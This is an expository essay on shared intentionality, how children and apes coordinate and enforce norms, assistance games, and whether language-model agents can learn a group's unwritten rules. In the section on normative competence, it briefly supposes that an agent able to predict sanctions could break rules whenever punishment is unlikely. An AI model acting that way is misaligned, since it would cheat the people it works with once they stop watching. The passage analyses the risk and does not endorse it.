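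Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello tested joint goals more directly in 2006. An adult played with children of 18 and 24 months, and with three young chimpanzees, in four activities that required two players. Two were problems with a reward. In one of these, one partner had to push up a cylinder so that the other could reach inside. The other two activities were games played only for their own sake, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that both partners held. At a set point the adult stopped and did nothing for 15 seconds. Every child tried at least once to get him to continue, for instance by pointing or looking at him and vocalising. None of the chimpanzees did. The chimpanzees could manage the problems but showed no interest in the games.

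In 2012, Warneken and colleagues found that children of 21 and 27 months encouraged an adult to resume a shared activity just as often when they could complete it alone as when they needed her help. This suggests that a child who calls an adult back to the trampoline is not doing so only because the child cannot work it alone. The children also encouraged the adult more when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling, which suggests that they took account of whether she still had the goal.

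Swapping roles is another test, because someone who has thought only about her own part must learn her partner's from scratch. In an experiment that Tomasello and colleagues describe, an adult held out a basket for an infant to put a toy in, then gave her the basket and took the toy. Some 12-month-olds and more 18-month-olds held out the basket and looked at him expectantly. The look suggests that they expected him to take over their former role, although they could have held out the basket just by copying him. In 2012 Grace Fletcher and colleagues had pairs of children or pairs of chimpanzees work an apparatus with two complementary roles. Both species managed it, and this was the first experiment to show that chimpanzees could. After a swap, three- and five-year-olds benefited from having played the other role, but chimpanzees did not.

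Partners also have to get started. Tomasello describes an experiment by Shona Duguid and colleagues in which two chimpanzees were each eating raisins when bananas appeared some metres away. They could get the bananas only by working together, and an animal that left its raisins could not go back to them. Economists call this kind of problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. If the raisins are worth 1 and a share of the bananas is worth 5 (the numbers are only illustrative), and p is the probability that the partner will come, leaving the raisins pays when:

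5p > 1, or p > 0.2

When the chimpanzees could see each other, one usually set off and the other followed. The follower took no risk, because it could see that its partner had gone. With a barrier between them, each had to guess whether the other would go, and they succeeded less often. Calling over the barrier might have helped, but the chimpanzees never communicated before leaving their raisins, whereas children in the same situation often did.

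After one call, the caller may not know whether her partner has heard, so she still has to guess whether he will come. If he answers, she knows that he heard her, but he may wonder whether she heard his answer. In practice, people stop worrying after an exchange or two, or they make eye contact and both know at once. Common ground makes it safe to give up something certain for a larger reward that depends on a partner.

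### Do apes make commitments?

Several researchers think that Tomasello underestimates apes, and Raphaela Heesen and Marlen Fröhlich introduced a collection of studies on the question in 2022. Joint commitment can mean the feeling of obligation between partners, or the process by which they establish that they are about to do something together and, later, that they have finished. Much of the debate depends on this distinction. As an example of the process, most people start a conversation with a glance and a greeting, and end it with something like "I really have to go".

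Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, looked for the same process in 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among captive apes. In interactions whose beginning the researchers could observe, bonobos exchanged looks and signals beforehand 90% of the time and chimpanzees 69%. Looks or signals also marked 92% of endings among bonobos and 86% among chimpanzees. Bonobos' openings and closings were shorter with close companions, much as people are less formal with friends.

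The figures for endings count even cases in which only one of the animals looked at the other. An ape may also glance at its partner before moving away to check that it is safe to leave, without feeling that it owes the partner a farewell. The shorter openings between friends are more interesting, although friends may need less reassurance that a play fight will not turn into a real one. In another study, *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, apes resumed joint activities after an interruption, but the researchers acknowledged that their data could not establish why. An ape that goes back to its grooming partner may just prefer that partner.

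The experiments with three-year-olds are more informative because the experimenters varied whether there was an agreement, which would be hard to do with chimpanzees. But even if apes feel no obligation, they might have joint goals in Bratman's sense, and the findings on openings and closings make that more plausible than it seemed in 2005. Tomasello replies that if apes really do all these things, we need to explain why they have not produced human-like cultural practices.

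### Whether the comparison was fair

Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and two colleagues objected in 2008 that Herrmann's team had not tested children and apes on equal terms. Every experimenter was human, so the children dealt with their own species, usually with a parent in the room, while the apes dealt with another. Herrmann and colleagues answered that the experimenters were human in the physical tasks too, and the chimpanzees did as well as the children on those. This shows that the apes were not too frightened or bored to perform, but it does not fully answer the objection. An ape can judge which dish holds more food without understanding the experimenter, but it has to understand her to interpret her gestures.

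Upbringing may matter even more than the experimenter's species. The apes lived in sanctuaries, whereas the children had grown up in homes full of people who pointed at things for them. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave similar tests to apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings and to apes raised in close communication with people. The second group did better, especially on communication, with scores much like those of the children in the 2007 study. Such apes are few and unusual, but the result means that the large gap in social scores cannot be due to species alone. (How much of the capacity is inherited is a separate dispute.)

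Moll and colleagues note that researchers routinely compare young children with juvenile or adult apes, so any difference could reflect age as well as species.

The finding that no chimpanzee tried to re-engage its partner is weaker still, since it rests on three animals. Evan MacLean and Brian Hare ran five experiments with 119 bonobos and chimpanzees in 2013. When a person stopped passing a ball back and forth, many of the apes tried to restart the game. With a partner of their own species, however, they preferred to play with an object alone. The motive to play with someone is therefore not uniquely human. Apes still differ from humans in that they seldom start such activities among themselves, do not appear to learn a partner's role from their own, and rarely communicate to plan together. The last two points rest on only a few experiments.

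### Learning by disagreeing

Shared goals also make collaborative learning possible, as with the two children puzzling over water in a narrower beaker. Such children can help each other because they may be wrong in opposite ways. In 1982 Gail Ames and Frank Murray paired first- and second-graders who had given conflicting wrong answers to problems of this kind, and asked each pair to agree on an answer. Some children later gave correct answers that neither partner had given before, and the paired children improved more than children who had not discussed the problem with a partner.

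Both the shared problem and the disagreement seem necessary. If one child is talking about the height of the water and the other about who gets to drink it, they will not correct each other. If they agree that the taller column holds more, neither has a reason to think again. Even when both conditions are met, children may not make progress. Jonathan Tudge found in 1992 that some children who predicted how a balance beam would tip did worse after working with a less advanced partner. They had no chance to see how the beam moved, so a confident partner could persuade them of a wrong answer.

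The partners therefore need a way to settle the matter that favours the better answer over the more confident child. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, argue that giving reasons provides one. From about age four, children comment on what someone has said, with remarks like "that's a good idea!" The idea then becomes an object of joint attention, which both children can examine and change as they might a tower of blocks. Between three and five, children also get better at justifying their proposals and begin to offer counter-arguments.

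According to O'Madagain and Tomasello, reason-giving began among people who had to make decisions together and agreed to follow the best-supported proposal, whoever had made it. They give the example of a newcomer choosing how to tie up her canoe. Most of her neighbours use several tight knots, but one uses a single unusual knot and explains that the tide cannot loosen it, while a tug on one loop will. With this explanation, she can choose that knot at once. Without it, she would have to wait for a storm to show which canoes stayed put, and her own might drift away.

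Knowing the reason for a step also helps when circumstances change. A cook who knows only that cassava pulp has to stand for two days cannot tell what to do if she has only one day. If she knows that the poison needs time to escape, she can look for another way to remove it, or decide to eat something else.

O'Madagain and Tomasello describe choosing by reasons as free, but it is free only if the listener can tell a good reason from a bad one. The owner of the unusual knot, for example, may be wrong about tides. The best evidence that people can judge reasons comes from problems whose solution is easy to recognise once somebody explains it. In one, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the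 rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students working alone got such a problem right, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. Groups do not have the same advantage when nobody can check the reasons, as with a poison that takes years to act.

### Language-model agents as partners

Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, argues that studying biological agents could help make AI models more human-like. In his view, species on the evolutionary line to humans had a series of qualitatively different, increasingly complex architectures for agency, and humans then formed shared agencies that they coordinate through language. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he distinguishes four kinds of agency: goal-directed, which began with the early vertebrates; intentional, which came with mammals; rational, which came with apes; and shared,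 which came with humans.

All of them are feedback control systems, which act towards a goal and check the result against it. A thermostat is a simple example, and the language-model agents of late 2026 do far more. An agent with a programming task writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. The agent can continue for hours and switch plans when one fails.

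Language-model agents acquired prediction and control in a different order from animals. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes brains as organs for controlling a body, with prediction as a by-product. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then give it tools for acting. The success of these agents shows that a system can pursue goals over many steps without following the evolutionary order. It does not settle whether they can share goals, because an excellent worker could do most of the same tasks alone.

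Suppose a woman and an agent spend an afternoon reorganising the software that runs her shop. The agent's instructions specify a result, so both are at least working toward the same one. Their common ground is good at first, since her request is in the agent's prompt and she knows that it is. After three hours it may be much worse. The agent has taken hundreds of steps, but she has read only a short summary of them, and the surrounding software may have shortened the conversation record to make room. Each may then rely on information the other lacks. A careful agent can repair this by reporting what it has done and asking before it relies on an assumption, as a careful colleague would.

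The agent also needs to keep track of what she wants as the work changes. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may plausibly describe a person's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them or revising it when new evidence arrives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes describing what someone thinks, which the leading models do about as well as people, from using that understanding while acting. Developers widely expect memory and tools to help agents use it, but the evidence so far is scarce and mixed.

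Roles are probably the easiest condition to meet. Written records contain both sides of many collaborations, and the woman can ask the agent to review her code instead of writing it. Commitment is harder to assess. An agent may remind her that it is waiting for an answer, but only because it cannot finish without one. Warneken's later experiment suggests a better test, in which the person says she wants to do a task together and then stops partway through, though the agent could easily finish it alone. An agent with a joint goal should find out whether she is coming back before it continues, while an agent whose only goal is the result should simply carry on. Passing would still be weak evidence if developers had trained the agent to check in with users, so the test would need unfamiliar activities and more than one way of dropping out.

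In 2023, *How could we make a social robot?* argued that large language models were not trying to communicate, because human communication is about getting a message across to someone in a particular situation, and the models only generated sequences of words. This claim is harder to defend for an agent that stops work to ask a user which of two price lists she meant. The question is about information that the user has and the agent lacks, and the agent's next action depends on her answer.

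### The assistance game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a mathematical model of a helpful machine in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now often call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. Both try to maximise the expected value of:

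Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is the person's action and rₜ is the robot's. θ is what the person wants, which the robot has to infer, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward, but the learner then adopts it as its own. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it learns that the person wants coffee and that it should help them get it.

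The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks with probability p that she wants curry for supper, and otherwise salad. Starting the right dish is worth 10, starting the wrong one is worth −10, and asking costs 1 but always gets a truthful answer. If the robot starts on the curry, the expected reward is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it asks first, the reward is 9. Asking is therefore better whenever:

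20p − 10 < 9, or p < 0.95

The person has a reason to make her wishes easy to infer. She might start with the onions if she were alone, since they go into both dishes, but with the robot watching she may do better to take out the curry powder first, even if that is slightly less efficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that in such games the person's best behaviour can differ from what she would do alone, because her actions also teach the robot what she wants. The robot can learn more if it expects her to be teaching, as in Shafto and colleagues' model of pedagogical reasoning.

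Two players can share a reward without having a joint goal. If the woman makes supper alone while the robot is charging, the reward for the meal is just as high, so the game does not favour cooking together unless she wants company. The woman and the robot are like the two walkers with the same destination, except that the robot does not yet know what the goal is.

The game assumes some of the players' common ground. Both know from the start that they share a reward and that only the human knows what it is, whereas a child and an adult have to establish what they are doing together. Real users may not know the rules, and someone who thinks the robot only follows orders will not bother to take out the curry powder first. The basic game has no joint attention, because both players can see the whole situation, although showing the curry powder resembles pointing.

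The roles are fixed, since the woman always knows what is worth doing and the robot always has to find out. The game also has no commitments. Partners make commitments because either might be tempted to leave, but the robot doesn't need to make one because it has no reward of its own to tempt it away. The woman can leave at any time without owing the robot an apology. This may be an advantage in a machine that is supposed to serve people.

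The same arrangement limits what the two can learn from each other. In the basic game, the woman cannot be mistaken about what she wants, so the robot has no reason to argue with her. The game therefore models instructed learning more than collaborative learning. Lawrence Chan and colleagues relaxed the assumption in 2019 by studying a person who learns what she likes as she goes along, so the robot has to help her explore. If a household has two cooks, and one wants curry and the other salad, there is no single θ for the robot to discover, and the cooks have to agree on a rule for whose turn it is to choose.

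## How children acquire and enforce norms

Suppose the two cooks who want different suppers have taken turns choosing for a month. This may be only a regularity, which arises because each works late every other night. If one of them chose twice running, a visitor would be surprised, but nobody would have grounds for complaint. The pattern may instead reflect a preference, if one cook likes variety and would be disappointed by a second night of curry. Or it may be a norm, in which case each cook ought to let the other have her turn. Even a lodger who always eats out, and does not care what is for supper, could then object if one cook chose out of turn.

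All three descriptions fit the same month of suppers, so a newcomer cannot tell them apart by tracking who chose when. She can learn more from how people react when someone breaks the pattern.

Young children follow a custom more readily than one person's preference, for example when choosing a teacup. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, found that this holds even when children have already picked something else for themselves. It also holds whether an adult or another child tells them about the custom or preference, so they are not just deferring to adults.

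### Protesting at a puppet

Following a norm is weak evidence of understanding it, because a child may only be copying or avoiding trouble. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) therefore used simple invented games to study how children react to other people's mistakes. In a game called daxing, an adult used a wooden bat to push a block along a board until it fell into a gutter. She also tipped the board so that the block slid in. In one condition she called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tipping as an accident. In the other she presented both as equally good options. A puppet named Max then tipped the board, after announcing in the first condition that he was going to dax.

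The 48 children, half aged two and half aged three, took part in both conditions. The researchers counted a protest as normative only if the child said how things should go, such as "No! It does not go like this!" They counted orders such as "Take the stick!" separately, because an order may express only what the child wants. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping was a mistake than when it was an option. Two-year-olds showed a difference only when the researchers included orders.

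In a second experiment, 24 three-year-olds first built with toy blocks and then learned a game in which players posted the blocks through holes in a wall. When Max came in and started building, children often protested if he had said he was going to dax. They hardly ever protested if he had said he would rather build, so they evidently did not object to building itself. But they may have been enforcing a norm about the use of a word, objecting to what Max said rather than to how he played, much as they would if he called a cat a dog. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question more generally how much such protests can reveal about early normative understanding.

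A child's silence is also hard to interpret. Children who had readily helped Max with simple tasks beforehand protested more during the games, so shyness probably kept some of the others quiet. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions are modulated by their parents' moral values* reports that when 46 preschoolers watched an adult do something wrong, 16 protested and 30 said nothing, but 17 of those 30 looked uncomfortable or angry.

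In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that children can infer a norm even when an adult neither teaches it nor uses words like "right" and "wrong". In a 2016 study by Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds saw an adult use an object once, apparently spontaneously. Many then protested when a puppet used it differently. The researchers called this promiscuous normativity, since a single act by one person is little evidence of a rule.

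### Who has to follow a rule

Norms apply to some people and not others, and three-year-olds seem to take this into account. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, told 64 of them that they, the experimenter and the puppet Max were all "Daxos", and offered them matching bracelets. Another puppet, Henri, wore a black bracelet, spoke with a French accent and called himself a "Fendi". Each child then watched one of the puppets either play four games differently from the experimenter or destroy four things she had made, for instance by puncturing a balloon on which she had drawn a flower. The experimenter had turned away and appeared to be writing.

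| What the puppet did | Protests at a puppet from the child's group (out of 4) | Protests at a puppet from another group (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the experimenter's work | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Played the games differently | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| Played the games differently (follow-up) | 2.06 | 0.75 |

The difference remained in a follow-up with 32 new children, which removed Henri's accent and the experimenter's phrase "We do it like this!" Either might have suggested that the rules were not meant for him. Children corrected both puppets equally often for failing at a practical task, such as pressing on a music box instead of turning the crank, so the difference was not simply due to fear of the outsider or greater eagerness to help their own puppet. They may have assumed that an outsider would not know the rules, although both puppets had watched the demonstrations.

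The researchers interpret the results as showing that children distinguish moral norms, which protect everyone, from conventions, which apply only to the people who share them. But the offences also differed in other ways. Puncturing the balloon did visible damage, and the children had probably been told many times not to break other people's things, whereas the games were new to them.

### Rules that children make up

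In all these experiments, the child learned the rule from an adult. In *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014) gave groups of three five-year-olds a four-metre marble run and left them to work out how to use it. One child had to release the marbles, another to bridge a hole with her hand, and the third to divert the marbles into a red bucket. The children won prizes if they collected at least 10 of the 20 marbles. Six groups played seven rounds a day for two days. On the third day, the researchers split up the groups and had each of the 18 children play with two newcomers.

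Of the 9,614 remarks the researchers analysed, only 734 (about 8%) contained normative words such as "must" or "right". These were most common at the start of the first day, when everybody was new to the task, and at the start of the third. General statements such as "that's how one must do it" were rare until the newcomers arrived, and then came mainly from the experienced children. These children often presented their own way of playing as the way to play, rather than saying "we played like this yesterday".

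The German word for "must" can also express practical necessity, as in "you must turn the key to open the door". The marbles did fall through the hole unless someone bridged it, so much of this language may have been ordinary technical advice. Better evidence comes from a group of three boys who decided that any marble that bounced out of the bucket had to go back to the start. They had already seen that these marbles counted towards the prize, and sending them back risked losing them. All three boys later taught this rule to their new partners. In another group, a girl proposed waiting for four marbles before emptying the bucket. Her partners refused, and she did not pass the idea on, which suggests that she did not treat it as a rule without their agreement. Both cases are anecdotes, and Göckeritz and colleagues acknowledge that children may have believed they were discovering an adult's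 rule rather than making one.

### Rewarding those who enforce

Enforcing a norm can benefit a group but leave the enforcer worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that scolding a child who breaks things would save each member of a class of 20 from 1 unit of future damage, and that the scolder would lose 3 units in effort and risk. The class would gain 17 units overall, but the scolder would end up 2 units worse off, so each child would do better to leave the scolding to somebody else. A child would have a reason to scold if the others rewarded her with more than 2 units of goodwill.

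In *Preschoolers value those who sanction non-cooperators*, Vaish, Herrmann and colleagues (2016) tested whether children reward people who enforce norms. They showed 24 four-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds videos in which a woman deliberately broke someone else's belongings, such as a doll. Two observers each remarked privately that this was not good. When the offender returned, one observer scolded her and told her never to do it again. The other only remarked that the doll was now lying on the table.

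Five-year-olds favoured the observer who had scolded in 76% of their answers to questions such as who had done the right thing and whom they would rather play with. When asked to share three cloth flowers between the observers, 20 of the 24 gave her at least two. Four-year-olds favoured her in 52% of answers, no better than chance, and 11 of the 24 gave her the larger share. The older children preferred her even though she had been less pleasant than the other observer. They may have liked her for defending the victim rather than for upholding a norm. Testing children with a broken game rule, which has no victim, would help separate these motives. It is also unclear how far children extend this goodwill to classmates who enforce norms. *How to Dax?* found no relation between how much preschoolers enforced norms and how much their classmates liked playing with them, but it measured enforcement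 against puppets, and the classmates may never have seen it.

### Tomasello's argument and Heyes's alternative

In *Young children enforce social norms* (2012), Tomasello and Schmidt argue that individual motives do not easily explain why children enforce norms. Children protest at mistakes that do not affect them, and they talk about how one does things rather than what they want. Children might obey norms only to avoid punishment, but a bystander is unlikely to be punished for ignoring a stranger's mistake. Tomasello and Schmidt conclude that children identify with their group and want to preserve its ways.

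Heyes (2023) offers a different explanation in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, arguing mainly against Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's theory that people inherit mental machinery specifically for detecting, storing and enforcing rules. Sripada and Stich cited as evidence that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal and appear early in childhood. Heyes replies that reading also matters a great deal, but writing is too recent for people to have inherited machinery for it. She adds that societies with similar problems could have developed norms independently, and that early development is evidence of inheritance only if children have had too little opportunity to learn. Most children hear adults approving and disapproving of things all day.

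Heyes starts from three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting in ways that the group approves of, enforcement is responding positively to such behaviour and negatively to its opposite, and commentary is saying what people should or should not do. She thinks that young children comply and enforce through general learning processes that they share with many animals, and that they later learn, largely through conversation, to think explicitly about what others expect. She cites evidence that children use words like "must" and "should" more often if their parents do. She also reports that Chinese children begin to favour people they have seen helping others at about three, and German children at about five. These findings make it likely that experience matters, but they do not rule out an inherited motive that experience develops.

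Her account gives reason to doubt that the child who protests at Max is unaffected. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and an unexpected event can be unpleasant in itself. A child who has just seen a block pushed with a bat may dislike seeing it slide down a tipped board. The child may also have learned that copying adults earns approval, and fear missing out on it. Either would give her a personal reason to make Max stop.

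The toy block experiment counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since the children objected to building even though they had just been doing it themselves. Heyes could reply that the word "dax" had made them expect something else. The experiment with Max and Henri is harder for her to explain, because both puppets played in the same unfamiliar way. She would have to add that children expect members of their own group to behave alike. That brings her closer to Tomasello, although expecting people to do something is still different from believing they ought to do it.

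Heyes suggests that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words", which young children have learned to use because they change what other people do. The marble run findings fit this account, as the experienced children used normative words most when they had newcomers to direct. But the account cannot explain why a child in Vaish and colleagues' experiment said that "you should scold people who break things". She was explaining a judgement about people in a video, whom she could not influence. Since Heyes expects commentary to develop gradually, an occasional remark of this kind from a four- or five-year-old does not seriously challenge her view. Her disagreement with Tomasello is mainly about two- and three-year-olds.

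She accepts that people sometimes follow norms and punish violators when they expect no reward, but thinks they can learn to do so. Victorian children who won smiles by standing up whenever an adult entered the room might have come to enjoy standing up for its own sake. A child who has often won approval for correcting others could likewise keep doing it when nobody is watching. The lack of an immediate reward therefore does not show that the child wants to preserve the group's ways.

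### Replies to Heyes

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy agreed with many of her criticisms of Sripada and Stich, but argued that she had overlooked a possible position between the two theories. Children might start with ordinary abilities to act on intentions and share them with others. These abilities would already include some sense of right and wrong ways to do things, because an action can succeed or fail. The three psychologists also pointed out that toddlers' protests depend on who owns an object, whether the players have agreed to a rule and whether the offender had a choice. Many of the experiments had controlled for how familiar the actions were.

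Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, praises this research but says that it seldom tests one theory against another. Researchers predict from shared intentionality that children will protest in one condition and not in another, and treat the theory as confirmed when the prediction holds. But if a theory of general learning makes the same prediction, the result does not support one theory over the other.

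Heyes proposed an experiment that might show whether children protest because of learned rewards or because they have grasped a norm from an adult's action. Researchers would first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then introduce a puppet. If learned rewards drive protest, children should object when the puppet copies the adult. If they have grasped a norm, they should still object when it does something else. But the rewards might teach the children a new norm, that in this game one does the opposite, and they would then object to copying under either explanation.

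A better experiment might set what is common against what people approve of. Children could watch several players dax by tipping the board while an adult corrects each of them, so that tipping would be familiar but wrong. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* made a related comparison and found that a group's actions influenced children more than its expressed attitude to them. This result favours Heyes, but what a child copies may differ from what she would protest about, just as many people cross on a red light with the crowd and still think it wrong.

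The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews raised a different problem. They shared Heyes's doubts about rules in the head, but suspected that her definitions assumed rules anyway, since complying and enforcing both require a rule. They proposed referring instead to patterns of conformity that a community maintains by encouraging those who conform and discouraging those who do not. Heyes answered that she could define her terms similarly. Compliance would be behaviour that the reactions of others in the group sustain, and enforcement would be behaviour that has this effect. The cooks' turn-taking would count as compliance if each sulked whenever the other skipped her turn, even if neither had ever thought of it as a rule.

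With this definition, researchers can look for norms in infants, monkeys or groups of AI agents without first settling what they understand. But it seems too broad. If older pupils regularly threaten a boy until he hands over his lunch money, their reactions keep his behaviour going, even if nobody involved thinks he ought to pay. To exclude such cases, researchers have to ask whether members of the group treat the behaviour as binding, which brings back the question of understanding that Heyes wanted to leave open.

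### When common looks right

Children's readiness to infer norms helps them fit in quickly. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reports that children can infer local norms after brief exposure to a new setting and adjust their behaviour to match. But this readiness also leads children to mistake mere regularities for norms. In a study Heyes describes, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that "that's not allowed". Adults make a similar connection. Across 30 European countries, people who rated a questionable practice, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more common also tended to rate it as more justifiable.

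It is reasonable to treat a common behaviour as some evidence of a norm, because norms make behaviour common. A calculation with mostly invented numbers shows how far this goes. Suppose a child joins a group of six who all listen to the same music, and gives a probability of 0.2 to there being a norm about it. With a norm, all six would conform with probability 0.9. Without one, they might still all listen to the same thing with probability 0.3, perhaps because they share a radio. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a norm as:

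(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The child should take the possibility seriously but not start correcting people. Suppressing a reaction is common even when a norm exists, since 65% of the preschoolers who watched the adult kept quiet about the breach. If bystanders stay silent at that rate, and never object when there is no norm, then seeing one member play something else while a bystander says nothing lowers the probability that there is a norm only to 0.33. If three bystanders independently say nothing, it falls to 0.17. Reactions can therefore correct a mistaken inference, but only if somebody breaks the pattern and the child sees several people let it pass, which may never happen in a group where everyone happens to behave alike.

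Mistaking a pattern for a norm matters more when the pattern is unfair. Suppose the boys in a class usually choose the game and the girls usually tidy up, only because two of the boys are pushy. A new girl who takes this for a norm may tidy up without complaint and scold another girl who doesn't, and some of her classmates may think well of her for it. If enough children make the same mistake and correct one another, the pattern becomes an actual norm.

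## Tests of whether language-model agents can learn a new group's rules

A girl who joins a new class has to learn its rules from what her classmates do and how they react. A language model can describe the customs of many groups because people have written about them, but that knowledge is little help with a rule that one class made up last week. In 2026, two research teams tested whether language-model agents can discover such rules. In both experiments, an agent joined a group that already had an unwritten rule.

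### Knowing norms and finding them out

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who took part in both experiments, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that a person placed in any human community, at any time, could work out how to behave there, an ability she calls normative competence. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define it as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust accordingly. A sanction is any response that penalises a breach of a norm, from silence to exclusion.

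The second step is often the hardest. Suppose a new employee sits in the chair by the window, opens a tin of fish and asks what everyone earns. If his colleagues go quiet, he knows he has done something wrong, but not which of the three actions was the mistake.

The essay also proposes a measure. Let V* be the average reward that an agent would earn across a range of groups if it knew each group's rules from the start, and V the average it earns when it has to find them out. The agent is normatively competent to within ε if:

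V* − V ≤ ε

If the only way to discover a rule is to break it, no agent can reduce ε to zero. A competent agent may also be untrustworthy, because an agent that predicts sanctions well can break rules when it is unlikely to be punished. The essay therefore treats compliance, which means following the rules even when punishment is unlikely, as separate from competence.

Hadfield thinks the usual ways of training models to behave well do not produce normative competence. Preference training fits a model to judgements people have already made. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. In both cases, developers fix the target before the model starts working with a group. Wynn and colleagues add that methods designed to represent many people's values, rather than an average, still treat those values as unchanging. The Knight essay argues that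 no such target can be complete. An agent that chooses suppliers for a shop may have instructions about price and quality, but none about a salesperson who insults a political party in an email. A human buyer would rely on local norms, which differ on whether such a remark should matter.

Even if this argument is correct, developers could train a model to find out and respect local customs, so that its behaviour varied from group to group while its aim stayed the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that a constitution favouring judgement over rules should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. Experiments are needed to show whether models can learn a group's norms from their prompts, as they can learn a new procedure.

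### Silly rules

The experiments need rules that a model could not state without observing the group, so a rule against stealing food would be a poor choice. Both teams therefore used what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls silly rules. Other people benefit directly when someone keeps an important rule, such as a speed limit, but gain nothing material when someone keeps a silly rule, such as a dress code. The people who live by a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

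The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine trips, of which the men used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system that tried to infer the purpose of these practices might drop the smoked feathers and surplus arrows as useless, and so break Awá rules. The best evidence that these are rules is that people mock one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, but he also keeps apart from the rest of the village, and they might mock him for that instead.

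Silly rules may be useful to a group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents. The agents did not know how many others would punish a rule-breaker, and they could leave if they expected too little protection. When an important rule was at stake, an agent gained 1 if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 if not. Silly rules had nothing at stake, so agents could use them to find out who punished without risking a loss. When being a punisher reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive if agents wrongly came to believe there were too few punishers, and they broke up sooner if there really were too few. When being a punisher reduced the payoff more, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

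Raphael Köster and colleagues found a related benefit in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Their agents learned by trial and reward to forage for berries. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after a delay. Agents could punish one another for eating a banned kind. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, the agents learned to enforce and obey the bans faster and more reliably, probably because they had more practice.

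### Separating a norm from a habit

An ideal newcomer would weigh each possible rule against what it saw. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that approximate this. The newcomer starts with a list of possible rules and updates the probability of each one whenever it sees another agent take an action a in a situation s:

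P(rule | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, rule) × P(rule)

The learning agent assumes that everyone else knows the rules and follows them while pursuing their own interests. If a hungry agent walks past ripe apples on another agent's land, the learner takes this as evidence of a rule against taking them.

In one experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules out of a possible 68. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. In some runs, for instance, it wrongly concluded that agents must not move when the nearby river was more than 55% polluted. The experienced agents had never moved in such conditions because they cleaned the river before it got that bad.

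These agents never sanctioned one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions would provide further evidence that a norm exists, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a woman joins an online forum where every message she has read is in lowercase and contains a smiley. She assigns each feature an independent 0.5 probability of being required. Members ignore a message with probability 0.8 if it breaks a rule and 0.05 if it doesn't.

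Her first message has capital letters and no smiley, and nobody answers. There are four possibilities: no rule, a smiley rule, a lowercase rule, or both. The silence had a probability of 0.05 under the first and 0.8 under each of the others, so the probability of a smiley rule is now:

(0.8 + 0.8) / (0.05 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.65

The probability of a lowercase rule is the same. Next she adds a smiley but keeps her capitals, and someone replies.

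| What she posts | Response | Probability of a smiley rule | Probability of a lowercase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Capitals, no smiley | Silence | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Capitals, smiley | Reply | 0.82 | 0.28 |
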